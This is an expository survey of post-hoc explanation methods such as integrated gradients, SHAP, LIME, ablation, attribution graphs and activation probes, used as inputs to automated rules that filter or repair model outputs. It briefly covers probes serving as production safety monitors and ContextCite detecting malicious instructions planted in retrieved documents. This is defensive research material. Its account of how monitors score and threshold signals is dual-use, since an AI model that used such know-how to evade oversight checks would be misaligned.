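# Reliability requirements for post-hoc explanations used as runtime decision inputs

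## How does an explanation become part of a decision?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a machine-learning model's output depended on. Software computes it from the finished model without changing it, usually for one output at a time. A familiar example is the heatmap beside a chest X-ray, brightest where the image contributed most to the diagnosis. Researchers developed these explanations for people to look at. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as "presenting textual or visual artifacts" that help someone understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then decides whether to believe the model.

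In some systems, no doctor reads the explanation. A program computes it, reduces it to a number, compares the number with a threshold and acts on the result. The explanation is then a runtime decision input, a quantity that an automatic rule uses while the system is running to change what the system does next. Whether it is good enough for this use depends on its faithfulness, stability and manipulability. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model's computation depended on. Stability is how little the explanation, or the decision based on it, changes when nothing relevant has changed. Manipulability is how far someone who stands to gain can change the explanation without changing what it is supposed to report. Plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, is a separate matter, and a faithful explanation may well look odd.

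### The methods

Most of the methods below are feature attributions, which give each part of the input (a pixel, word, sentence or column) a number for its contribution to the output. An early version for image classifiers was the saliency map of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel changed very slightly.

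That is a narrow thing to measure, and it can miss the obvious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for an output that it alone determined. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

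IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution, 1. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, for the model f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients return (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither answer is a mistake, because each compares the prediction with a different baseline.

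SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows its way of sharing credit from cooperative game theory. Start from the average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it brings. Because the order matters, SHAP averages over all orders. If v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, feature i out of d receives

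φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. There are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, so for most models software estimates the sum from a sample. Averaging over orders can also disagree with integrated gradients even when both are computed correctly. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first number, while averaging over orders gives each number half. They call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". A rule that acts whenever the second number's contribution exceeds 0.25 would act under averaging over orders but not under integrated gradients.

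LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with random parts missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attributions. In 2016 this took around ten minutes per image for a large image network, which is acceptable for research but far too slow for checking every output.

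Grad-CAM takes much less computation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small feature maps before classifying it. The method weights each map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mention, that omits evidence against the class.

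Ablation removes part of the input, runs the model again and measures what changes, so it needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to image classifiers by covering portions of the picture. Leave-one-out ablation removes each part in turn, which takes one extra run per part. For language models, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of runs in *CONTEXTCITE* by deleting random subsets of sentences and fitting a sparse linear model to the outcomes. In one example, they used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

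Attribution graphs follow the computation inside a language model. The method in Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* replaces some of the model's layers with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then traces individual steps through this replacement model. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the graph's nodes are input tokens, active internal features and candidate outputs, and an edge's weight is the source node's activity times the strength of its linear connection to the target. The substitute is imperfect, so researchers add a correction for its errors. The replacement model then behaves exactly like the original, but only on the input for which they computed the correction (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)".

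An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect something such as deception or a high-stakes conversation. It is not strictly an explanation, because it shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model used it to produce its output. Probes are included here because software uses them at runtime in the same way as explanations. It turns a quantity from inside the model into a number and acts when that number crosses a threshold. Probes have also moved further from research into running systems than most explanations have. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a diagnostic technique for finding out what a frozen model's internal states contain became an active safety monitor. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes the appeal of probes to how little extra computation they need, since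 they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

### The pipeline

Whatever the method, the route from explanation to action is the same. A model f receives an input x and produces an output f(x). An explanation method takes the model and the input and returns an explanation e(f, x), close to the notation that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use for explanations of single predictions. A scoring function r reduces it to an explanation score s, and the system compares s with a threshold t:

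x → f(x) → e(f, x) → s = r(e(f, x)) → is s ≥ t? → action

The action may be to release the output, withhold it, repair it, choose another candidate, or escalate the case to a person or a stronger model. For a probe, the activations take the place of e and the probe is r.

Besides f and x, the explanation depends on the baseline, on how the method represents a missing feature and, for LIME or sampled SHAP, on the random draws, none of which the notation shows. Someone has to settle all of these before deployment, and changing any of them can change s even when the model stays the same.

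The scoring function r discards almost everything in the explanation, and the designer chooses what it keeps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reduced each heatmap to its "anatomical enrichment", which is the share of the attribution that falls within the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 66% of the attribution lies in a region covering 40% of the image, the enrichment is 1.65, and a map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by area makes sense because hospitals frame the chest differently. But the region includes both the heart and the lungs, so when the finding is a collapsed lung, a map centred on the heart can score as well as one centred on that lung.

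*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to describe a use of explanations in terms of four things: an unknown state of the world, the available actions, a utility that depends on both, and a signal made up of the input, the model's prediction and the explanation. Here the state is whether f(x) is acceptable, and the utility reflects the loss from releasing a bad output or withholding a good one. On this view, an explanation is worth including if it leads to better actions than the input and prediction alone would allow.

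### Four sentences and a threshold

Suppose someone asks a language model when a museum opens on Sundays and supplies four sentences of context. The model answers "11 o'clock", with a log-probability of −0.4. The system then deletes each sentence in turn and recomputes the log-probability of that answer. This is ordinary leave-one-out ablation, with invented figures.

| Sentence removed | Log-probability of the answer | Drop |
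|---|---|---|
| 1. The museum is on Mill Street. | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2. On weekdays it opens at 9. | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3. On Sundays it opens at 11. | −4.4 | 4.0 |
| 4. Tickets cost 8 euros. | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The explanation e(f, x) is the list (0.1, 0.3, 4.0, 0.0). The drop of 4.0 means that the answer becomes about 55 times less probable without sentence 3. Let the score s be the largest drop, which is 4.0 here. One can base the threshold on a criterion from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who count a source as relevant if excluding it changes the response's probability by a factor of at least 2, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.69. The score exceeds this threshold, so the system releases the answer. If the drops had been (0.02, 0.01, 0.20, 0.01), no sentence would have had much effect on the answer, which would presumably have come from the model's memory or been fabricated, and the system would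 have withheld it.

If the score s is instead the largest drop as a share of all the drops, the same explanations give the first answer 0.91 and the second 0.83, and a threshold of 0.8 releases both. The second answer barely depends on the context, but it scores high because most of that dependence is on one sentence. An accurate explanation can therefore still lead to a bad decision if the rule that uses it is bad.

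The largest-drop rule can also fail. Suppose sentence 4 had read "Sunday visitors are admitted from 11". Removing either Sunday sentence would leave the other in place, so both drops might be around 0.3, and the rule would withhold an answer that the context supports twice. Deleting random subsets of sentences helps here because some deletions remove both. A more basic problem is that the rule can release a wrong answer. If the model misreads sentence 2 and answers "9 o'clock", removing that sentence causes a large drop, and the rule releases the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support it. Ablation finds the causes, so the four numbers don't show whether the sentence supports the answer.

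### When a rule is the reader

A person looking at the misread case would probably catch it, since the highlighted sentence is about weekdays. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately flawed classifier, trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students could recognize the fault without a label because they already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. An automated rule could check for snow only if its designer had thought of it beforehand. A rule that scored the explanations by how tightly the attribution clusters might well have passed them.

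A rule also applies the same threshold to every case. A radiologist expects evidence for an enlarged heart in the middle of the chest and evidence for a thickened lung lining at its edge, and reads the two heatmaps accordingly. Chapagai and colleagues observe that because a monitor applies one rule to every finding, its behaviour depends on the mix of findings and errors at the hospital where it runs, which nobody knows in advance. They also note that much earlier work examined whether a heatmap looks right, whereas a deployed system needs a signal, available without labels, that a particular prediction is probably wrong.

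Finally, a misleading heatmap may do no harm if the doctor ignores it, but the system acts on any error that puts s on the wrong side of t. An error that leaves s on the same side of t does not change the decision. In the museum example, the largest drop could be off by 3 and the system would still send the answer. In that respect, a rule needs less accuracy from the explanation than a reader who studies all of it. A rule is also easier to test, because its designers can run it on thousands of past cases and count the mistakes.

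### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the museum rule checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The rule is meant to detect wrong answers, so a wrong answer counts as a positive case.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Released | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of wrong answers that the rule withholds (60 of 100, or 0.60). The false positive rate is the share of right answers that it withholds (90 of 900, or 0.10). Precision is the share of withheld answers that are wrong (60 of 150, or 0.40). Coverage is the share of all answers that the system releases (850 of 1,000, or 0.85). Of the 850 released answers, 40 are wrong, or 4.7%, compared with 10% without the rule.

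Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the rule kept its recall and false positive rate, it would withhold 6 wrong answers and 99 right ones, for a precision of about 0.06. Precision can also be low in real systems. In the radiograph study, the convolutional network's positive findings had a precision of 0.358 at the hospital that supplied its training data, so nearly two in three were false alarms before anyone added a check.

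A more cautious system decides fewer cases. Chapagai and colleagues show this trade-off with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the decisions a system keeps against the share of decisions it keeps. At two hospitals in Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's positive findings lowered the share that were false from 0.566 to 0.421, but the other half would have to go to someone else.

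These figures all apply to a single threshold. AUROC describes the score across every threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have largest drops of 0.2 and 0.9, and three right answers have 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0, with lower values being more suspicious. The wrong answer has the lower value in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

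A good AUROC does not guarantee good decisions, because decisions also depend on where the threshold is set. When Chapagai and colleagues applied the convolutional network to radiographs from Stanford using the thresholds from its training hospital, its recall for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, even though its AUROC for edema at Stanford was 0.83. These results are for the classifier's own output score, not an explanation score, but any score that a rule compares with a threshold can fail in the same way.

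## How do systems use explanations to filter, select and repair outputs?

The museum rule compares one number, which its designer picked by hand, with a threshold. Most systems that researchers have built instead turn the explanation into a list of numbers and train a second model on labelled past outputs to find the patterns that go with mistakes. The scoring function r is then itself a machine-learning model, so nobody has to decide in advance what a suspicious explanation looks like or understand why the score works.

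### Learning which explanations go with mistakes

In an early example, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) worked with PilotNet, a small convolutional network that outputs a steering angle from a car's front-camera image. For each frame, they computed a saliency map showing where the network responded, by multiplying together the averaged feature maps of successive layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to predict from this map how far PilotNet's angle would be from the correct one. A good model makes too few mistakes for the second network to learn from, so they produced the training maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet.

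If the predicted error exceeds five degrees, the system alerts the driver to take over. The researchers measured the share of unsafe frames that this rule would catch, and compared it with the share it would catch if the second network received the camera image instead of the map.

| Steering angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30°–60° | 56% | 51% |
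| 60°–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped considerably on gentle curves but not at all on the sharpest turns. However, the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and a predictor that raised an alarm on every frame would catch 100% of failures. PilotNet steers worst in sharp turns, so a second network that had only learned to recognize sharp turns would also catch many failures there. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the higher figures in the bottom row may reflect PilotNet's weakness on such turns.

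*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) has a better control. The base model answers questions by picking a phrase out of a passage. It was trained on one dataset and made many more mistakes when the researchers applied it to three unfamiliar ones. One of these, SQuAD-Adv, adds to each passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question and contains a wrong answer.

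For each answer, LIME or SHAP masks words and gives every word i an attribution φᵢ. The system also labels each word with simple properties, such as its part of speech and whether it belongs to the question or the passage, and adds up the attributions for each property v:

F(v) = Σ φᵢ over the words i that have property v

One of these sums is the total attribution to proper nouns in the question. If someone asks who designed the Mill Street museum and "Mill Street" has almost no influence on the answer, the model may well be answering about another museum. A random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, takes all the sums as input and returns a score that replaces the model's own confidence. It needed only 500 labelled answers from the new dataset. When the score is low, the system can withhold the answer.

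The control is a random forest that uses the same word properties, the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of passage and answer, but no attributions, so the difference between the last two columns below is the value the attributions add.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the verdict: model's confidence | Control forest | Forest with LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
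| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

Attributions added almost 7 points on SQuAD-Adv and about 1 point on the other two datasets. This is probably because most errors on SQuAD-Adv come from the distractor sentence and produce similar attributions. When the system answered only the quarter of SQuAD-Adv questions to which it gave the highest scores, its average F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) was 92.3, compared with 82.9 for the control. An F1 of 92.3 is roughly what the base model achieves on the questions it was built for. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all three datasets.

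### Withholding an output because its explanation is poor

A system can also reject a prediction for lack of a good explanation, whether or not the prediction is right. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, define this as a separate task. Their argument is that a model relying on the wrong features can still be accurate and confident, so a filter based on confidence will let it through. If q is a score for the quality of an explanation and t a threshold, the system outputs

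- nothing, if q(x, f, e) < t
- the prediction f(x) together with the explanation e(f, x), otherwise.

The REX method trains a classifier to produce q from SHAP feature attributions and numerical estimates of how faithful and stable those attributions are. The threshold can depend on how many cases people have time to handle.

In the first set of experiments, on five tabular datasets, the researchers counted an explanation as good if it was plausible and was not among the least faithful 10% or the least stable 10%. They assessed plausibility without human judges, by checking whether the attributions mostly agreed with lists of features that ought to matter and features that ought not to. They based these lists on clinical guidelines for the two medical datasets and on fairness constraints or suspected spurious correlations for the others.

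REX separated good from poor explanations with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.99, better than every alternative on every dataset. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because two of the three tests are cut-offs on the faithfulness and stability estimates that REX receives as inputs. Part of the task is therefore just to recover a threshold on an input.

The second experiment avoids this problem. A model estimated the probability that a football shot would result in a goal, and people who knew the sport rated the explanations for 1,050 shots on a five-point scale, five people per shot. An average below 3 counted as poor, and the researchers dropped explanations on which the raters disagreed too much. REX scored a modest 0.64, while the model's confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

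Confidence did far worse on one of the medical datasets, where the task was to tell sleep from wakefulness. Its AUROC for ranking good explanations above poor ones was 0.24, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A system that released only confident predictions would have favoured those with poor explanations, which REX is meant to stop.

Stradiotti and colleagues note that REX does not optimize predictive performance, and they suggest combining it with a confidence filter. On its own, REX can withhold a correct prediction with a faithful explanation because the explanation looks odd. Withholding it makes sense if a person will read the explanation. If only a program acts on the output, rejecting predictions with implausible explanations reduces coverage, and these experiments don't show that the system gives fewer wrong answers as a result.

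### Detecting answers that the documents do not support

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and places them in the language model's context. The model can still contradict the documents or add details of its own, which researchers call hallucination. "Attribution" often has a different meaning in this area. For example, *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for methods that make sure retrieved references support a response. The two detectors below use the model's internals instead.

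*TPA* (Lu, Lu et al., 2025) divides the probability of each token in the answer among seven sources. As a language model processes a token, it builds up a vector, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other tokens, then a feed-forward network, which holds much of what the model memorized in training, makes its own addition. TPA converts the vector into a provisional probability for the token before and after each addition, and attributes the change to that addition.

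In a made-up example, a single-layer model gives a token a provisional probability of 0.01 at the start, 0.30 after the attention block and 0.50 after the feed-forward network. A final normalization step raises it to 0.80. Each step is credited with the probability it adds, so the initial embedding gets 0.01, attention 0.29, the feed-forward network 0.20 and the normalization 0.30.

The attention block's 0.29 needs a further split, because it mixes information from the question, the documents, the answer so far and the current token. Attention consists of parallel units called heads. If head h raises the token's raw score by z_h, its share is

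exp(z_h) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

If two heads raise the score by 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. Each head's share is then divided among the four sources in proportion to its attention to each. If the first head directs 80% of its attention to the documents and the second 10%, the documents get 0.29 × (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1), or about 0.18.

The parts add up to 0.80. As with completeness in integrated gradients, this fixes the total but not how it is divided among the parts. The exponential is always positive, so when attention as a whole raises the probability, even a head that pushed against the token gets credit for the increase.

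Whether a contribution is suspicious depends on the word, since heavy reliance on memorized knowledge is normal for "the" but worrying for a name. TPA therefore averages each of the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per answer. A group of five classifiers then uses these numbers to judge the answer.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder to re-express a model's activations as a long list of features. Few features are active at once, and many match a recognizable concept. RAGLens records how strongly each feature responds to each token of the answer, keeps the highest value per feature, and selects the features that carry the most information about past hallucinations. An additive model then applies a separate curve to each selected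 feature and sums the results to estimate the risk of hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature responds to numbers and dates that are not in the documents and raises the estimated risk, while another responds to words from the documents and lowers it. Because these features merely correlate with hallucinations, RAGLens is closer to an activation probe, which some production monitors use, than to an explanation of the answer.

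Both papers tested their detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinations. They report the same AUROCs on it for ReDeEP, an earlier method that contrasts memorized knowledge with context, so their figures are probably comparable.

| Model that wrote the answers | ReDeEP | TPA | RAGLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

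TPA did better on Mistral 7B, with 0.91. Its results on a second dataset, Dolly, deserve less weight because the paper's table lists an impossible AUROC of −0.0089 for a competing method.

It is less clear how long either rule stays valid. A large contribution by the final normalization to a number is a strong sign of hallucination in Llama 2 7B, but a sign of a sound answer in the 13B version. Lu and colleagues take this as a reason to train a detector for each model, and a fixed rule copied from one model to the other would fail. RAGLens has a similar problem across datasets. On Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on the AggreFact dataset, but one trained on AggreFact scored 0.53 on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to RAGTruth's wider range of tasks.

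Neither method checks the documents for errors, so an answer that faithfully repeats one passes. Extracting TPA's features also takes about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre GPU, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a conversation.

### Choosing the context and answering again

Systems usually select among complete answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. According to *SCATR* (2026), recent methods compute that score from token probabilities, without using explanations. ContextCite selects earlier, using random ablations to determine which sentences the model sees on a second attempt.

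Let v be a list of ones and zeros that records which sentences remain, and p(v) the probability of the original answer given those sentences. ContextCite draws a few dozen random lists, computes p(v) for each, and fits

log[ p(v) / (1 − p(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

The left-hand side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most weights to zero, which works because an answer typically depends on only a few sentences. Each weight wᵢ is the attribution of sentence i.

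To repair an answer, the system keeps only the k sentences with the highest weights and has the model answer again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, keeping between 2 and 128 sentences. The average F1 score improved on both datasets. Language models often overlook relevant details in long contexts, and pruning removes distracting text.

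Keeping only the k highest-weighted sentences can also remove the evidence the model needs. In the museum example, when the model misreads the weekday sentence, that sentence has the highest weight. With k = 1, the system keeps it and discards the sentence about Sundays, so the model can no longer get the answer right. A larger k makes this less likely.

The same weights can serve as a filter. The researchers gave the model only the highest-ranked sentences, asked it whether its statement was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This predicted correctness substantially better than asking the same question with the full context. Ablation finds the sentences that caused the statement, and the question then tests whether they support it.

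A third use is to find malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved document. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, and some guardrails for tool-using agents apply a similar idea to actions. A high rank does not by itself show that a sentence is malicious, because some sentence also ranks first in a clean document, usually the one with the answer. ContextCite therefore proposes that a person inspect the top-ranked sentences.

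RAGLens tries to repair answers by returning its findings to the language model. In the simpler version, it warns the model that its answer may contain a hallucination, and the model revises the answer. The more detailed warning also points to the words where the suspicious features were most active. The researchers tested both versions on 450 answers from Llama 2 7B and had three language models judge the results, with two people judging a subset of 45.

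| Judge | Hallucinated: original | After a general warning | After a warning that marks words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge ranked the three conditions in the same order, which is the best evidence that marking words helps, but the effect is small. According to the language models, the more detailed warning lowered the hallucination rate by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points, while o3 and GPT-4o differed by 27 points on the original answers alone. The human ratings showed a larger drop, with 32, 28 and 25 hallucinated answers out of 45 in the three conditions. No condition had the model revise its answer without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone.

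The marked words show what led the detector to its verdict, but not why Llama wrote them. This may be enough for an editor, who has to remove an unsupported date regardless of why Llama wrote it.

### Checking a reasoning step by its attribution graph

Language models often work through a problem in written steps, and one wrong step can make the result wrong. A verifier can check the text of these steps, as *LCoT-GV* (2026) does by using models to judge how the statements relate and connecting them in a graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of the model's internal computation instead. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), tests whether the structure of this graph reveals that the computation went wrong.

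To make attribution graphs possible, the researchers first replaced every feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. This is a network trained to reproduce the block's output using 131,072 features, of which it keeps only the 128 strongest. At the last token of each reasoning step, CRV builds an attribution graph by tracing influence backwards from the most likely next tokens, through the active features, to the input. It then prunes the graph to the nodes and connections that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

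CRV computes a fixed list of numbers from the pruned graph, in three groups. The first describes the graph as a whole: how many features remain, how probable the top next token is and how spread out the probabilities are. The second contains statistics on the features' activations and influence, and a count of active features in each layer. The third measures how dense the connections are, whether a few hubs carry most of the influence, how many separate pieces the graph has, and how long the shortest path from input to output is. A classifier built from many small decision trees uses the list to estimate whether the step is wrong.

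Training it required labelled steps, which the researchers took from solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A larger language model judged every step. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which the program and the model agreed. They also cut each solution off after its first error, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Wrong steps were rare, at 0.2% for Boolean expressions, 1.2% for arithmetic and 6.6% for GSM8K.

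The table gives the AUROC for every combination of training and test task. The baseline is the best of ten simpler scores.

| Tested on | Best baseline | CRV trained on Boolean | on arithmetic | on GSM8K | on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When trained and tested on the same task, CRV clearly outperforms the baselines, partly because of which baselines it was compared with. The strongest ones need only the model's output scores and no labels, whereas CRV was trained on thousands of labelled steps. The activation probes did have labels, but they scored only 0.53 to 0.56, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything.

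On arithmetic, removing only the feature statistics lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, and removing only the overall description lowers it to 0.90. The structure of the graph gives the method its appeal, but removing only the connections has the smallest effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.91.

The result largely disappears across tasks. When CRV was trained on one task and tested on another, it beat the baseline in only one of six combinations, with training on arithmetic and testing on Boolean expressions. Two of the six scores fell below 0.5, which means the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on each of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error signatures are domain-specific.

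Even with the best result, most of the steps a filter flagged would be correct. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, CRV also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. About 120 of every 10,000 steps are wrong, so the filter would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, or 32 for each error caught. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the wrong steps means flagging 80% of the correct ones.

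CRV still reaches 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on GSM8K when it builds the graph before the model writes the step. In principle, a system could then intervene before the error appears.

The researchers tried such interventions in two cases. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 14 by 7, although it should have added 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and in the graph, a last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication was unusually active. They set that feature to zero and reran the model from the same point. It computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

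The second expression was −(5 + 4 × 9). The model had reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. The researchers suspected too little multiplication had caused the error, since a leading minus sign amounts to multiplying by −1. They strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model answered −41.

These two examples are good demonstrations that a single feature can change a computation, but people selected and interpreted them, and the two repairs worked in opposite directions. The paper describes the result as a proof of concept and does not report a success rate or how often the same intervention would spoil a correct step. Another obstacle is that building a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler checks. The researchers present CRV as an instrument for analysis, not as a verifier for live systems.

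### What each rule assumes

Each of these systems acts on an assumption about what the explanation reveals, and some need more than one.

| System | What its rule assumes |
|---|---|
| Steering failure predictor | The saliency map predicts how wrong the steering angle is |
| Question-answering calibrators | The distribution of attribution over types of words predicts whether the answer is correct |
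| REX | A prediction with a poor explanation should not go out, even if it may be correct |
| TPA | The sources of each token's probability predict whether the documents support the answer |
| ContextCite, pruning | The highest-ranked sentences caused the first answer, and a better answer needs the same sentences |
| ContextCite, hidden instructions | Planted text is a cause of the answer and a stronger one than the rest of the context |
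| RAGLens, detection | Internal features predict whether the documents support the answer |
| RAGLens, feedback | The marked words are the place to edit |
| CRV, detection | The graph predicts whether the step is correct |
| CRV, intervention | The selected feature caused the error, and changing it will repair the step |

Prediction is the least demanding of these assumptions because the explanation need not be faithful. It only has to differ between good and bad outputs, and keep differing in the same way. Labelled cases can establish that the difference exists, but the second condition failed when the normalization signal reversed between two sizes of Llama 2 and when CRV was applied to a new task.

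Causal claims require an experiment on the model, such as deleting the sentence and checking whether the answer changes. To justify intervening at a particular place, a study must show that a change there improves the output more than a change elsewhere would. CRV's AUROC of 0.92 therefore supports using it to flag arithmetic steps, while the evidence for using it to repair them comes from the two expressions.

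## What do explanations need when a person reads them?

TPA gives its classifiers 126 numbers per answer, which no person has to interpret. An explanation for a person must be short enough to take in and plausible enough to consider. Ideally, it also lets the reader predict what the model will do (simulatability). If the model's output affects the reader, for example by denying them a benefit, they may want to dispute the reasons for it, so the explanation must also be open to challenge (contestability).

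### Plausibility and brevity

One way to measure plausibility is to have people mark the parts of an input that they consider important and check how well the explanation matches. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, instead showed 800 crowd workers only the words that an attribution method ranked highest and asked them to guess the category of the text. With five words per film review, the workers' majority vote was right for 74% of reviews when integrated gradients chose the words, 30% when LIME did and 25% when the words were random. (Workers could also answer "I don't know", so random words did worse than a coin toss.)

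LIME's result does not show that its explanations were unfaithful. If the classifier relied on an odd word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word, and the workers would learn nothing from it.

LIME is brief by design. As Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, sets out, it chooses the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f on inputs near x (πₓ defines "near"), and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting the features with a nonzero weight. A heavier penalty on complexity gives a shorter explanation but usually a worse match. That can be a good trade for someone who can only keep six features in mind. A program can process six hundred just as easily, although a classifier needs more labelled cases to learn from a longer list.

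### Simulatability

To test simulatability, researchers have people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations and compare their accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a definite improvement only for LIME on tabular data. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let participants edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Participants predicted the model's outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help even when the model was linear.

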